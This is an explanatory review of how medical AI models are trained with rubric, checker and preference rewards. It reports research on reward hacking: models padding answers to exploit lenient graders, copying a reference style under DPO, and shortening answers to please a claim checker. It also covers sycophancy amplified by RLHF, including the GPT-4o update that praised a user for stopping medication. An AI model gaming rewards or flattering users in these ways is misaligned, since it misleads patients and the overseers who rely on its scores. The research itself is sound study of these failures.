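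Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether ibuprofen is safe for back pain. The answer warns about bleeding, suggests paracetamol without giving a dose, and tells the patient to ask a pharmacist.

| Criterion | Weight | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Says that ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding | +8 | 8 |
| Suggests paracetamol and gives a maximum daily dose | +5 | 0 |
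| Lists black stools and vomiting blood as reasons to seek urgent care | +4 | 0 |
| Advises asking a doctor or pharmacist | +3 | 3 |
| Recommends aspirin instead | −5 | 5 |

The answer earns 16 of 25 points, so its reward is 0.64.

### HealthBench and physician agreement

HealthBench (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known collection of medical rubrics. It has 5,000 health conversations, each with its own criteria written by physicians, and researchers use it to test and train models. Its scoring differs slightly from the formula above. It subtracts points for undesirable content and divides by the positive points alone, so the warfarin answer would score 11/20, or 0.55.

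Physicians also marked model answers against 34 "consensus criteria" that apply to many conversations. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed the resulting 60,896 marks, which cover 29,511 pairs of an answer and a criterion. Two physicians usually marked each pair, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the pairs.

Much of the agreement on the other 77.5% could be due to chance. Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people marking at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time (0.77² + 0.23²). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is just under 0.4.

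To compare graders with physicians, researchers usually average the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" marks. On this measure, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives 0.65 for the average physician against other physicians and 0.71 for GPT-4.1, HealthBench's grader. The higher score doesn't make GPT-4.1 a better judge than a physician, because if physicians' marks scatter around a shared view, a grader that always gives that view will match each physician more often than they match one another.

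Agreement also depends on the benchmark. It was 0.756 between two physicians on the Japanese version described in *JHealthBench-L* (2026), and 0.826 between an automated judge and physicians on *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark. But the two Japanese physicians' total scores for the same answer still differed by 0.235 on average, where 1 is a perfect score, so the reward for a single answer can depend heavily on who marks it.

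Most of this disagreement looks like noise. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in marks, which means few physicians were consistently strict or lenient. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds that physicians disagreed, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. But a study of disagreement can't detect a preference that all the physicians share, and a single language model marking every answer will apply its own preferences throughout training.

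### A weak grader and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical questions, using rubrics from RubricHub, a collection generated by language models. The two main medical runs differed only in the grader. The researchers used a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) as a reference grader for evaluation only.

The weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria, and the strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92.1%. The weak grader wrongly credited 10.3% of all criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8%. According to the panel, the untrained model satisfied only about 25% of the rubric by weight. At that rate, the weak grader would credit about 28.5 of every 100 criteria (25 − 6.8 + 10.3), and more than a third of those credits, which earn the model reward, would be wrong.

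To see what training added, the researchers defined an exploitation rate. At each checkpoint, they took the criteria that the training grader credited now but had not credited 25 steps earlier, and measured the share that all three panel models rejected:

$$E = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

Here $w$ is a criterion's weight, $N$ is 1 if the credit is new, and $J$ is 1 if the panel unanimously rejects it. If new credits total 40 points and the panel unanimously rejects 26 of those points, the rate is 65%.

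The rate on medical questions rose from 39% to 65% under the weak grader but stayed between 15% and 21% under the strong one. Larger models trained with the weak grader were no safer. At 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate also began near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The starting level mostly reflects the grader's ordinary mistakes, so the rise is better evidence of exploitation. Part of the rise could occur without more mistakes, because as the model runs out of genuine improvements, a larger share of the credited criteria are credited wrongly. But the number of wrongly credited criteria also grew.

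HealthBench scores, which came from a different grader and different rubrics, show the same divergence:

| Training step | Trained with weak grader | Trained with strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

With the weak grader, the score peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain (the paper's text gives a quarter, but its table gives 19%), while the training reward kept rising. With the strong grader, the score levelled off near its peak. Each setting had only one training run, so the drop of 1.5 points is weak evidence by itself, although the panel's scores also peaked in the middle of training and then slipped.

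The panel's grades are not the clinical ground truth. Measured against about 3,200 marks by medical experts, the average F1 was 0.763 for the weak grader, 0.802 for the strong one and between 0.797 and 0.809 for the panel members. The strong grader therefore matched the experts as well as the panel members did. Panel members agreed with one another on 95% to 97% of medical criteria, so some apparent grading errors may only be departures from grading tendencies that large language models share.

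### How graders make mistakes

Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model explain each wrongly credited criterion, 53,447 in all across medicine and science, and sorted the explanations into three groups of similar size. The warfarin rubric can illustrate each one:

- **Partial credit for a compound criterion (36.0%).** The answer suggests paracetamol but gives no maximum dose, and the grader credits the whole criterion.
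- **Treating something implied as stated (34.6%).** The answer says only that the two drugs "don't mix well", and the grader assumes that this means bleeding.
- **Loose matching (29.4%).** The answer warns about an upset stomach, and the grader accepts this in place of black stools and vomiting blood.

The first mistake would raise the reward of the example answer from 0.64 to 0.84. All three mistakes favour vague answers that touch on the right subject, and a model can learn to write such answers for any question. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions for both graders, and those proportions hardly changed during training.

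A grader may also reward features that have nothing to do with medicine. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted such preferences by adding a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen feature. Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for praising its own answer. The model learned to produce the rewarded feature sooner when that feature tended to appear in good answers from the start, much as the rewarded phrases in the arithmetic experiments spread alongside correct sums.

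### When the rubric itself is biased

A stronger grader can't make up for criteria missing from the rubric. To test this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the model trained with the strong grader against the base model on 500 medical questions. The same three panel models judged each pair of answers with the rubric and again without it. They chose the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but chose the base model's on 78.4% when they didn't.

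The judges without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The judges' instructions favored shorter answers. They included conciseness as a quality to rate and required the judges to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. No physicians compared the answers. The reversal was also milder on HealthBench questions, where the judges without a rubric chose the base model in 57% of the pairs that had a clear winner under both methods.

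The rubrics' weighting is a likely explanation. About 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and less than 9% depended on the answer being free of errors or unwanted content. Rubric writers can list the facts an answer should mention but not every false statement it might make.

Suppose the model adds a paragraph to the warfarin answer. It lists black stools and vomiting blood as warning signs, then claims that spinach makes warfarin stronger, when the vitamin K in spinach weakens it. The list earns 4 points, which raises the reward from 0.64 to 0.80. No criterion mentions spinach, so the false claim does not lower the reward.

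During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Answers met more of the criteria that reward content (from 27.6% to 42.5% by weight) and slightly fewer of those that penalise errors and unwanted material (from 51.6% to 49.6%). Among answers to the same question, those that met more of the content criteria also tended to contain more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false didn't change. The added claims were apparently about as accurate as the rest, so answers with more claims contained more false ones. This is a correlation, and the researchers did not test the explanation by changing the rubrics.

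Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested more directly whether rubric-based scoring detects errors. They used a language model to insert one clinical error into an otherwise unchanged answer, then scored both versions with the same rubric and grader. On HealthBench and two other benchmarks, the scores often stayed the same. In one example, a hundredfold overdose barely changed the score. Twelve clinical reviewers, including doctors, medical students and physiotherapists, examined 117 of the altered HealthBench answers. In 80.3% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

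Rubrics did catch errors when a criterion named the specific fact. In a separate test with difficult false answers, removing the fact-checking criteria raised the share of ties between true and false answers from 3.6% to 39%. Adding criteria for known types of error and checking claims against retrieved documents both helped, but both also flagged some of the original answers. The added criteria work only for errors that somebody anticipated.

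### The self-internalization gap

Calling three large models to check every criterion is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore developed a measure that needs only the model in training. At each checkpoint, they put the rubric in the model's instructions and sample ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then calculate how probable those same answers are for the same model without the rubric. The self-internalization gap is

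$$\Delta = \text{mean}\big[\,\ell(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) - \ell(\text{answer} \mid \text{question and rubric})\,\big]$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. The gap is normally negative and approaches zero as the model comes to write, unprompted, the way it writes when it can see the rubric. For example, if a typical token has a probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.45 without it, the gap is ln(0.45/0.50) = −0.105. If training raises the second probability to 0.48, the gap narrows to −0.041.

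Answers written with the rubric in view are a useful target because the panel scores them highly. Before training, they scored 0.75 on the medical questions, compared with 0.25 for ordinary answers. They stayed at about 0.75 or higher throughout training with the weak grader, while ordinary answers never rose above 0.38.

Within each run, the gap correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97. Under the weak grader, the gap stopped narrowing partway through training, so a developer tracking it could stop there and keep that checkpoint. The grader's own reward would not have revealed this stopping point, because it was still rising near the end of training.

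For the three model sizes trained with the weak grader, stopping at the narrowest gap gave a panel score at most 0.13% below the best. Stopping at the highest training reward gave a score between 0.45% and 1.81% below the best. The difference is small because the panel's scores were fairly flat after their peak. It could be larger in runs with a steeper decline.

The gap measures how much of the rubric the model has learned, so it can't reveal bias in the rubric itself. In the medical run with the strong grader, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training, yet judges without a rubric preferred the base model to the final model.

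### Changing how the criteria add up

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the decline in quality to missing penalties. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, published in September 2026, attributes it more to summing the scores for each criterion, because a model that misses the one decision that matters can regain the points by adding easy extras. The study edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical questions and recorded how the reward changed. Naming an extra item without explaining it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

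The proposed remedy, ProRubric, has a language model sort the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. An answer earns a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also specifies a failure, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit.

One training question comes from a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria have a total weight of 233, including 59 for the group of criteria on recognising an emergency. A response that misses one emergency criterion with a weight of 10 loses 10/233, or 4%, of the reward under a plain sum. ProRubric removes the weight of the whole group, so the same response loses 59/233, or 25%.

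The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with several versions of the reward and scored the resulting models on HealthBench in two ways. Coverage is the usual score on the criteria for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on the physicians' consensus criteria, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
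| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, maximum length halved | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, strong penalty for drifting from the original model | 28.4 | 49.3 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the grader | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so how the scores are added up does matter. Length alone explains little. The strong drift penalty preserved appropriateness mainly by preventing the model from learning much.

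For example, the model trained on a weighted sum replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which is not to bury an emergency referral in a long answer. The ProRubric model's reply was half as long and met both criteria.

ProRubric only partly fixes the problem. Appropriateness remained 17 points below the untrained model's, because points from different groups still add up and extra material still raises the score. Asking the grader for one overall score worked about as well and is simpler. Training the model to imitate high-scoring answers, without reinforcement learning, gave an appropriateness score of 66.3 and matched ProRubric on the ordinary HealthBench score.

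The measured loss also depends on the judge. Training on a weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28 points when DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the main judge, scored the responses, but by only 8 when the judge was a model from the same family as the training grader. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's agreement with physicians was slightly lower than physicians' agreement with each other (0.62 versus 0.65), and the gap was much wider on complex responses (0.45 versus 0.57). DeepSeek-V4-Pro had also written ProRubric's groups, although groups from a different model gave similar results.

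A June 2026 project at Google tried to improve the criteria instead. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built RubricsTree, a hierarchy of more than 100 yes/no criteria that experts refined using 4,000 real questions from users of a health assistant. A language model selects the criteria relevant to each question. Its agreement with a separate panel of six experts reached a kappa of 0.787, compared with 0.431 for an existing method based on general principles. Using RubricsTree as a training reward raised Qwen models' HealthBench scores by up to 66.7% of their starting value.

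This gain isn't directly comparable with ProRubric's. RubricsTree still combines its criteria in a weighted sum. HealthBench scores also rose in the other experiments, even as answers got worse by other measures. A test of appropriateness, or a comparison by judges without a rubric, would show whether better criteria prevent this.

In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) took a third approach. They trained on one class of criteria at a time, such as accuracy or completeness, so that points for one class couldn't offset failures in another during that stage. Over five seeds, Qwen3-4B scored 0.716 on HealthBench with this method, compared with 0.690 with a weighted sum. These scores differ greatly from those in the table at least partly because the graders and scoring methods were different, so the scores can't be used to rank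 the remedies.

### Checkers that give every claim the same label

Checking each claim against medical literature should address errors that a rubric doesn't mention. In *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026) added such a checker to the reward for Qwen2.5-7B, which could search medical texts before answering. The checker splits an answer into claims and labels each one as supported by the retrieved evidence, contradicted by it or neutral. The reward is

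$$R = r_{\text{base}}\,(1+\phi) + P, \qquad \phi = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k\,p_k$$

where $r_{\text{base}}$ measures similarity to a reference answer and format, and $P$ is a penalty for missing tags or very short answers. $K$ is the number of claims, $p_k$ is the checker's confidence, and $s_k$ is +1 for a supported claim, 0 for a neutral one and −1.5 for a contradicted one.

Suppose two answers both have a base reward of 0.5 and no penalty. The first has two supported claims and one neutral claim, and the second has one supported, one neutral and one contradicted claim. With a confidence of 0.9 for every claim, φ is 0.6 for the first and −0.15 for the second, so their rewards are 0.80 and 0.425. If the checker labels every claim neutral, φ is zero and both answers get a reward of 0.5, so GRPO doesn't reinforce the better-supported answer over the other.

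This happened when Ji and colleagues had Meditron-3-8B, a medical language model, label claims by comparing the probabilities it gave to the three labels. It labelled 97% to 99% of the claims neutral, while a small classifier trained for the task labelled 54% as supported. A further-trained version of Meditron and the classifier had similar accuracy on standard tests (81.2% and 84.1%), so accuracy didn't predict the failure.

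The share of supported claims was zero partly because the system cut the retrieved evidence to 256 tokens, often leaving only a sentence or two. Allowing 768 tokens raised the share to 35.7%. Splitting the answers into simpler claims added little, but replacing Meditron's scoring with GPT-4o-mini's raised the share to between 65.6% and 77.5%.

When the checker was GPT-4o-mini, which marked most claims as supported, average answer length fell from 394 to 130 characters, because a short answer has fewer claims that evidence could contradict. An answer with one safe claim and a confidence of 0.9 has a φ of 0.9, higher than either answer in the example. Rubrics have the opposite effect, because they reward each additional mention. When the researchers penalised short answers, the model stopped searching for evidence on 98% of questions. After they added a bonus for searching, the model switched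 to Chinese in some runs, which the checker's English instructions didn't handle.

Ji and colleagues' quality scores don't establish their conclusion that a moderate signal trains better models than a strong one. On a measure of similarity to physicians' answers, the model scored 0.600 with the classifier and 0.591 with GPT-4o-mini, each from a single run, and the researchers accept that this gap could be noise. With Meditron's nearly constant labels, it scored 0.599. All three scores were well above the untrained model's 0.538, so most of the improvement must have come from other parts of the training, such as the base reward and the required answer format. A developer who looked only at these scores would not have noticed that Meditron's labels contributed almost nothing.

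## Preferences of clinicians and patients as training labels

The writer of a rubric has to decide in advance what a good answer contains. In RLHF, a rater only reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. This suits qualities that are hard to list, such as tact. But the label doesn't include the rater's reason, so the reward model has no information about whether the rater liked the advice or the wording.

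### From choices to a reward

Most reward models of this kind use the Bradley–Terry model, which treats each choice as a noisy comparison of two scores. If answers A and B have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater picks A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Two answers with equal rewards each have a predicted 50% chance of being preferred, and an answer whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. Only the difference in reward between answers to the same question matters, so adding the same constant to both rewards changes nothing.

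Now suppose that raters respond to an answer's quality $q$ and also to a feature of its style, such as a reassuring tone. Let $s$ be 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and let $b$ be the strength of the preference for it. A rater then picks A with probability

$$\sigma\big((q_A + b\,s_A) - (q_B + b\,s_B)\big)$$

This is the same formula with $q + bs$ in place of $r$, so the best-fitting reward is $r = q + bs$. If $b$ is 0.5, raters who see two equally good answers choose the reassuring one 62% of the time.

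The policy then trains to maximise its average reward minus a penalty, $\beta$ times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. This problem has an exact solution, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use to study biased preferences:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. (In their notation, β is the inverse of the penalty.) To compare a reassuring answer with an equally good plain one, divide one probability by the other. Quality and $Z$ cancel, which leaves

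$$\frac{\pi(\text{reassuring})}{\pi(\text{plain})} = \frac{\pi_0(\text{reassuring})}{\pi_0(\text{plain})} \times e^{b/\beta}$$

With $b$ = 0.5 and $\beta$ = 0.1, the factor is $e^5$, or about 148. If the two answers were equally likely before training, the trained model gives the reassuring one 99.3% of the time, although raters preferred it only 62% of the time. Training can also favor a reassuring answer that gives worse advice. If its quality is 0.3 lower, its reward is still 0.2 higher, so its odds rise by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4.

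### Why more raters don't help

Hiring more raters makes the estimate of $b$ more precise without moving it towards zero. The 62% has a standard error of about five percentage points with 100 comparisons of equally good answers and half a point with 10,000, so the reward model learns the bias more exactly from the larger set. Raters' choices would balance if half of them liked reassurance and the other half disliked it equally. As with physicians' marks on HealthBench, checks on agreement between raters can't reveal a bias they share.

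*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that raters' working conditions could bias preference labels. Many raters are paid contractors, and some may also label distressing content. If prolonged strain made them favour emotionally validating answers, many labels would shift in the same direction. The paper proposes a way to test this hypothesis but has no evidence yet that the shift occurs.

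The factor of 148 depends on several assumptions. Quality and style must add up as in the formula, every rater must have the same $b$, and the reward model must fit their choices well. Training must also reach the exact solution, which real runs seldom do. GRPO changes the scale of the rewards when it divides by their standard deviation, so a given $\beta$ doesn't always restrain the policy equally. The calculation best serves to illustrate how raters' mild preference for a style can lead a model to use it in nearly every answer.

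As with any label bias, training can amplify the style only if the starting model sometimes produces it. Shapira and colleagues apply the analysis to sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's belief even when it is false. They argue that amplification nearly disappears if the starting model is confident enough to ignore the user's view. That holds for weak training, but multiplying the odds of a sycophantic answer by 148 would raise its probability from 1% to 60%. The probability would have to start at about one in 10,000 to stay below 2%.

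### What lay people and physicians reward

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 patient questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, an online health platform, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians judged 56% of GPT-3's answers accurate. The researchers then ran three experiments with about 100 lay people each. In the second, participants each rated ten answers without knowing who had written them.

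| Rating | Accurate AI answers | Inaccurate AI answers | Doctors' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1 to 5) | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| Understood the answer (1 to 5) | 4.58 | 4.48 | 3.97 |

Inaccurate AI answers scored at least as well as doctors' answers on every measure, but only the difference in understanding was statistically significant. Clarity might explain this, but length doesn't, since all three kinds of answer averaged 40 to 47 words. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no and explained in short, abrupt sentences that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drain. GPT-3 replied in smooth prose that the surgery might help but that this was "not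 guaranteed".

The comparison between accurate and inaccurate AI answers matters more for reward modelling. If the trust ratings were roughly normally distributed, a random accurate answer would be rated above a random inaccurate one about 56% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, that corresponds to a reward difference of 0.24, so a style preference of 0.5 for the inaccurate answer would outweigh it.

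This figure is a rough guide because participants rated single answers rather than choosing between two. Each question had only one AI answer, so the accurate and inaccurate answers were to different questions. The "inaccurate" category is also broad, since three verdicts of "maybe" from the four physicians were enough to put an answer in it. The participants were only imagining themselves as patients and had nothing at stake.

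Six physicians who didn't know who had written each answer found no significant difference between GPT-3 and the doctors in accuracy, strength or completeness. Three who did know rated GPT-3 significantly lower on all three. Shekar and colleagues interpret this as a bias against AI, which is plausible, but the two groups were different people, and the second had already assessed GPT-3's answers. They also cite an earlier study in which expert evaluators found ChatGPT's replies to patients on an online forum to be better and more empathetic. Neither result shows which qualities physicians favor when they choose between two model answers that differ in accuracy and style.

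Physicians also have biases about the diagnosis itself. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of anchoring, in which a doctor who has seen "asthma" in a patient's chart gives too little weight to signs of heart failure. A physician rater could likewise prefer the model answer that keeps to the charted diagnosis. Anyone who reads the same chart could make the same mistake, so adding raters might not help. The paper doesn't measure how often anchoring affects preference labels.

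### When the preferred answer has its own style

Expert comparisons are expensive, so developers of medical models often label a dataset's reference answer as preferred and the model's own answer as rejected instead. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-Grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) studies how this affects models that answer questions about medical images.

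They used direct preference optimization (DPO), a related method without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning loop. DPO rearranges the exact solution above to express the reward through the policy itself:

$$r(y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Direct preference optimization adjusts the policy until its implicit reward fits the recorded choices under the Bradley–Terry model. A bias in the choices therefore reaches the policy directly.

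Reference answers tend to be short and structured, while the model's own answers are longer and more explanatory. Brevity therefore predicts the label in nearly every pair, even though no rater has expressed a preference for it. The model can satisfy the training objective by copying the references' style without interpreting the image more accurately. In the experiments, its answers shrank to the references' length and it became better at ranking the preferred answer first, but its medical accuracy stayed low. The researchers call this stylistic reward hacking.

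In two other sets of pairs, built to isolate the effect, both answers had the same style and differed only in clinical content. The table gives the accuracy of HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, a medical model, on two sets of questions about medical images. Closed questions have a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no.

| Training pairs | SLAKE, closed | SLAKE, open | VQA-RAD, closed | VQA-RAD, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
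| None (before preference training) | 70.3% | 47.5% | 68.6% | 40.5% |
| Reference preferred to the model's own answer | 73.6% | 47.8% | 70.9% | 38.9% |
| Both answers in the reference style | 80.8% | 52.4% | 73.6% | 44.2% |
| Both answers in the model's style | 79.4% | 55.4% | 71.7% | 39.5% |

With the usual preference pairs, accuracy on open questions barely changed on SLAKE and fell slightly on VQA-RAD. Matching the style of the two answers in each pair gave better results on every measure, although using the model's style for both helped little with open questions on VQA-RAD. Some of the improvement may have come from the matched answers differing in only a few words, which also makes the clinical error easier to learn from.

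In one of the paper's examples, the model was asked whether a chest X-ray showed preserved angles between the diaphragm and the ribs, which would suggest that no fluid had collected there. The original model correctly said yes and explained why. After DPO, it answered "No". On another X-ray, the same one-word answer corrected a false report of lung consolidation.

The researchers' own method, FIRE-MPO, edits only the clinically wrong words in the model's answer and applies the reward only to the edited words. It also shows the model a copy of the image with the relevant area obscured, and penalises the model if it still gives the correct answer. Average scores were 5.3 points higher than DPO's with HuatuoGPT-Vision and 4.7 points higher with a general-purpose Qwen model.

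They also argue that DPO places little reward on medical words. In a comparison of three methods on correct X-ray reports, DPO gave those words the highest reward only 14% of the time and FIRE-MPO did so 59% of the time, with 33% expected by chance. But this only ranks the methods against each other, so it doesn't show what share of DPO's own reward went to medical words.

The same problem can arise with human raters and a separate reward model. The *QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical model from Alibaba that serves millions of users. Annotators compared answers to tens of thousands of real queries, and a reward model learned from their choices. To stop the policy from gaming this reward, for example by writing longer answers, the team repeatedly had annotators label new outputs from training and updated the reward model.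 This corrects a reward model that overestimates how much annotators like length, but if the annotators themselves prefer long answers, their new labels will contain the same preference. The team set the KL penalty to only 0.01. For $b$ = 0.5, the formula above then gives a factor of $e^{50}$, so the penalty would hardly restrain a shared bias.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the best-documented case from a deployed product, the raters were patients and other users. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The update made the model more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which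 had been holding sycophancy in check, and notes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

A small change in weights can reverse the direction of training. Suppose the primary signal takes 0.3 points from an answer that endorses a false belief, while user ratings give it 0.5. If user ratings have a weight of 0.5, the total is −0.05, and with $\beta$ = 0.1 the odds of that answer fall by about 40%. If their weight rises to 0.8, the total is +0.10, and the odds grow by a factor of 2.7. (OpenAI has not published its actual weights.)

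Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the new reward used the same kind of label, so a model that had learned to please raters would do well in these tests. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive results and released the update.

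The problem was clear within two days. OpenAI changed GPT‑4o's system prompt on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good.

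OpenAI acknowledged that the model had validated doubts, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, which raised concerns about mental health. CNN (2025) reported that one user told ChatGPT they had stopped their medication and begun a spiritual awakening, and it replied, "I am so proud of you. And — I honor your journey." *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, by Gerken for the BBC, described the same exchange, and OpenAI declined to comment on it. This is a single user's account, and neither OpenAI nor the news outlets measured any effect on patients' health.

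The case fits the Bradley–Terry analysis, but it doesn't isolate the effect of user ratings because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI also describes its explanation as an early assessment. A controlled test would train the model with and without the new reward and keep everything else the same.

### Giving biased choices less weight

Horter and colleagues keep the human labels but give less weight to those that look biased. A language model reads each comparison and estimates the probability $D$ that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. The weight is

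$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\theta - D)}}$$

where $\theta$ sets the point at which the weight falls to one half and $k$ sets how sharply it falls. The weight multiplies the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry formula. With $k$ = 10 and $\theta$ = 0.5, a choice with $D$ = 0.8 gets a weight of 0.05 and one with $D$ = 0.2 gets 0.95. Three biased choices then count for much less than one sound choice.

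The main experiment used about 29,000 questions designed to provoke 29 cognitive biases. The researchers simulated the raters and labelled the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. They then trained a reward model and used GRPO to train Mistral-7B against it.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4% |
| Trained with equal weights | about 1.7% |
| Trained with bias-based weights | 67.6% |

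The first two rows show how completely a policy can adopt a majority bias. The improvement in the third row depended on whether the judge recognised the bias. The gain over equal weights was above 80 points for the 21 types of bias on which the judge was more than 85% accurate, but at most one point for the four types on which its accuracy was near chance. The researchers had also used 20 labelled examples of each type to determine where to reverse the judge's verdicts.

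A language model with the same bias toward reassurance or length as the raters would not flag that bias, so the method may fail on the stylistic biases that seem most likely in medical preferences. Horter and colleagues also acknowledge that using a language model to overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism. They defend the method on the grounds that psychologists have long documented the biases it targets.

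### Clinicians who override recommendations

Hospitals already collect another kind of preference data when clinicians override a computer's recommendation. The rejected recommendation and the action the clinician took instead form a preference pair. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes training on these overrides. It cites a review in which override rates for medication alerts ranged from 46% to 96% across studies.

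Clinicians may override a recommendation for reasons unrelated to its quality, such as doubt about their ability to carry it out. In an example from Singh and colleagues, a system recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that reduces hospital admissions for heart failure by about 26%. Of 50 primary care clinicians, 35 refuse because they have never started a patient on it and don't trust their own skill. A standard Bradley–Terry model would give the recommendation a reward 0.85 below the alternative. With $\beta$ = 0.1, training would divide the odds of the system recommending the drug by nearly 4,800. Singh and colleagues call this loss of correct but difficult recommendations suppression bias.

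They therefore multiply the reward difference by a factor that grows with the clinician's competence in the relevant field. A second model estimates competence, and training alternates between the two models. The framework sorts overrides by cause:

- **Context:** the clinician knows something that the system doesn't, such as that the patient has stopped taking a drug.
- **Judgment:** the clinician has the same information and disagrees, for example because the patient's potassium is too high.
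- **Workflow:** the clinician agrees but lacks the time or staff to act.
- **Protocol:** the clinic's rules require something else.
- **Capability:** the clinician lacks the skill or confidence to carry out the recommendation.

Only overrides that reflect a clinician's judgment directly train the reward model. Clinicians don't label their reasons for overriding, so the system has to infer them from patterns of behaviour. If it treats frequent disagreement as a sign of low competence, it could discount the clinicians who have noticed a real fault in its advice. Patients' later outcomes would provide a check on these inferences. Singh and colleagues developed the framework while working on a live deployment but have not yet reported results.

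Weighting by competence shares a limitation with weighting by cognitive bias. A low weight treats a choice as nearly random, but biased choices err in the same direction, so enough of them can still outweigh the reliable ones. When Horter and colleagues raised the ratio of biased to sound labels from 3:1 to 5:1, accuracy fell from 67.6% to 53.5%.

### Explicit clinical criteria

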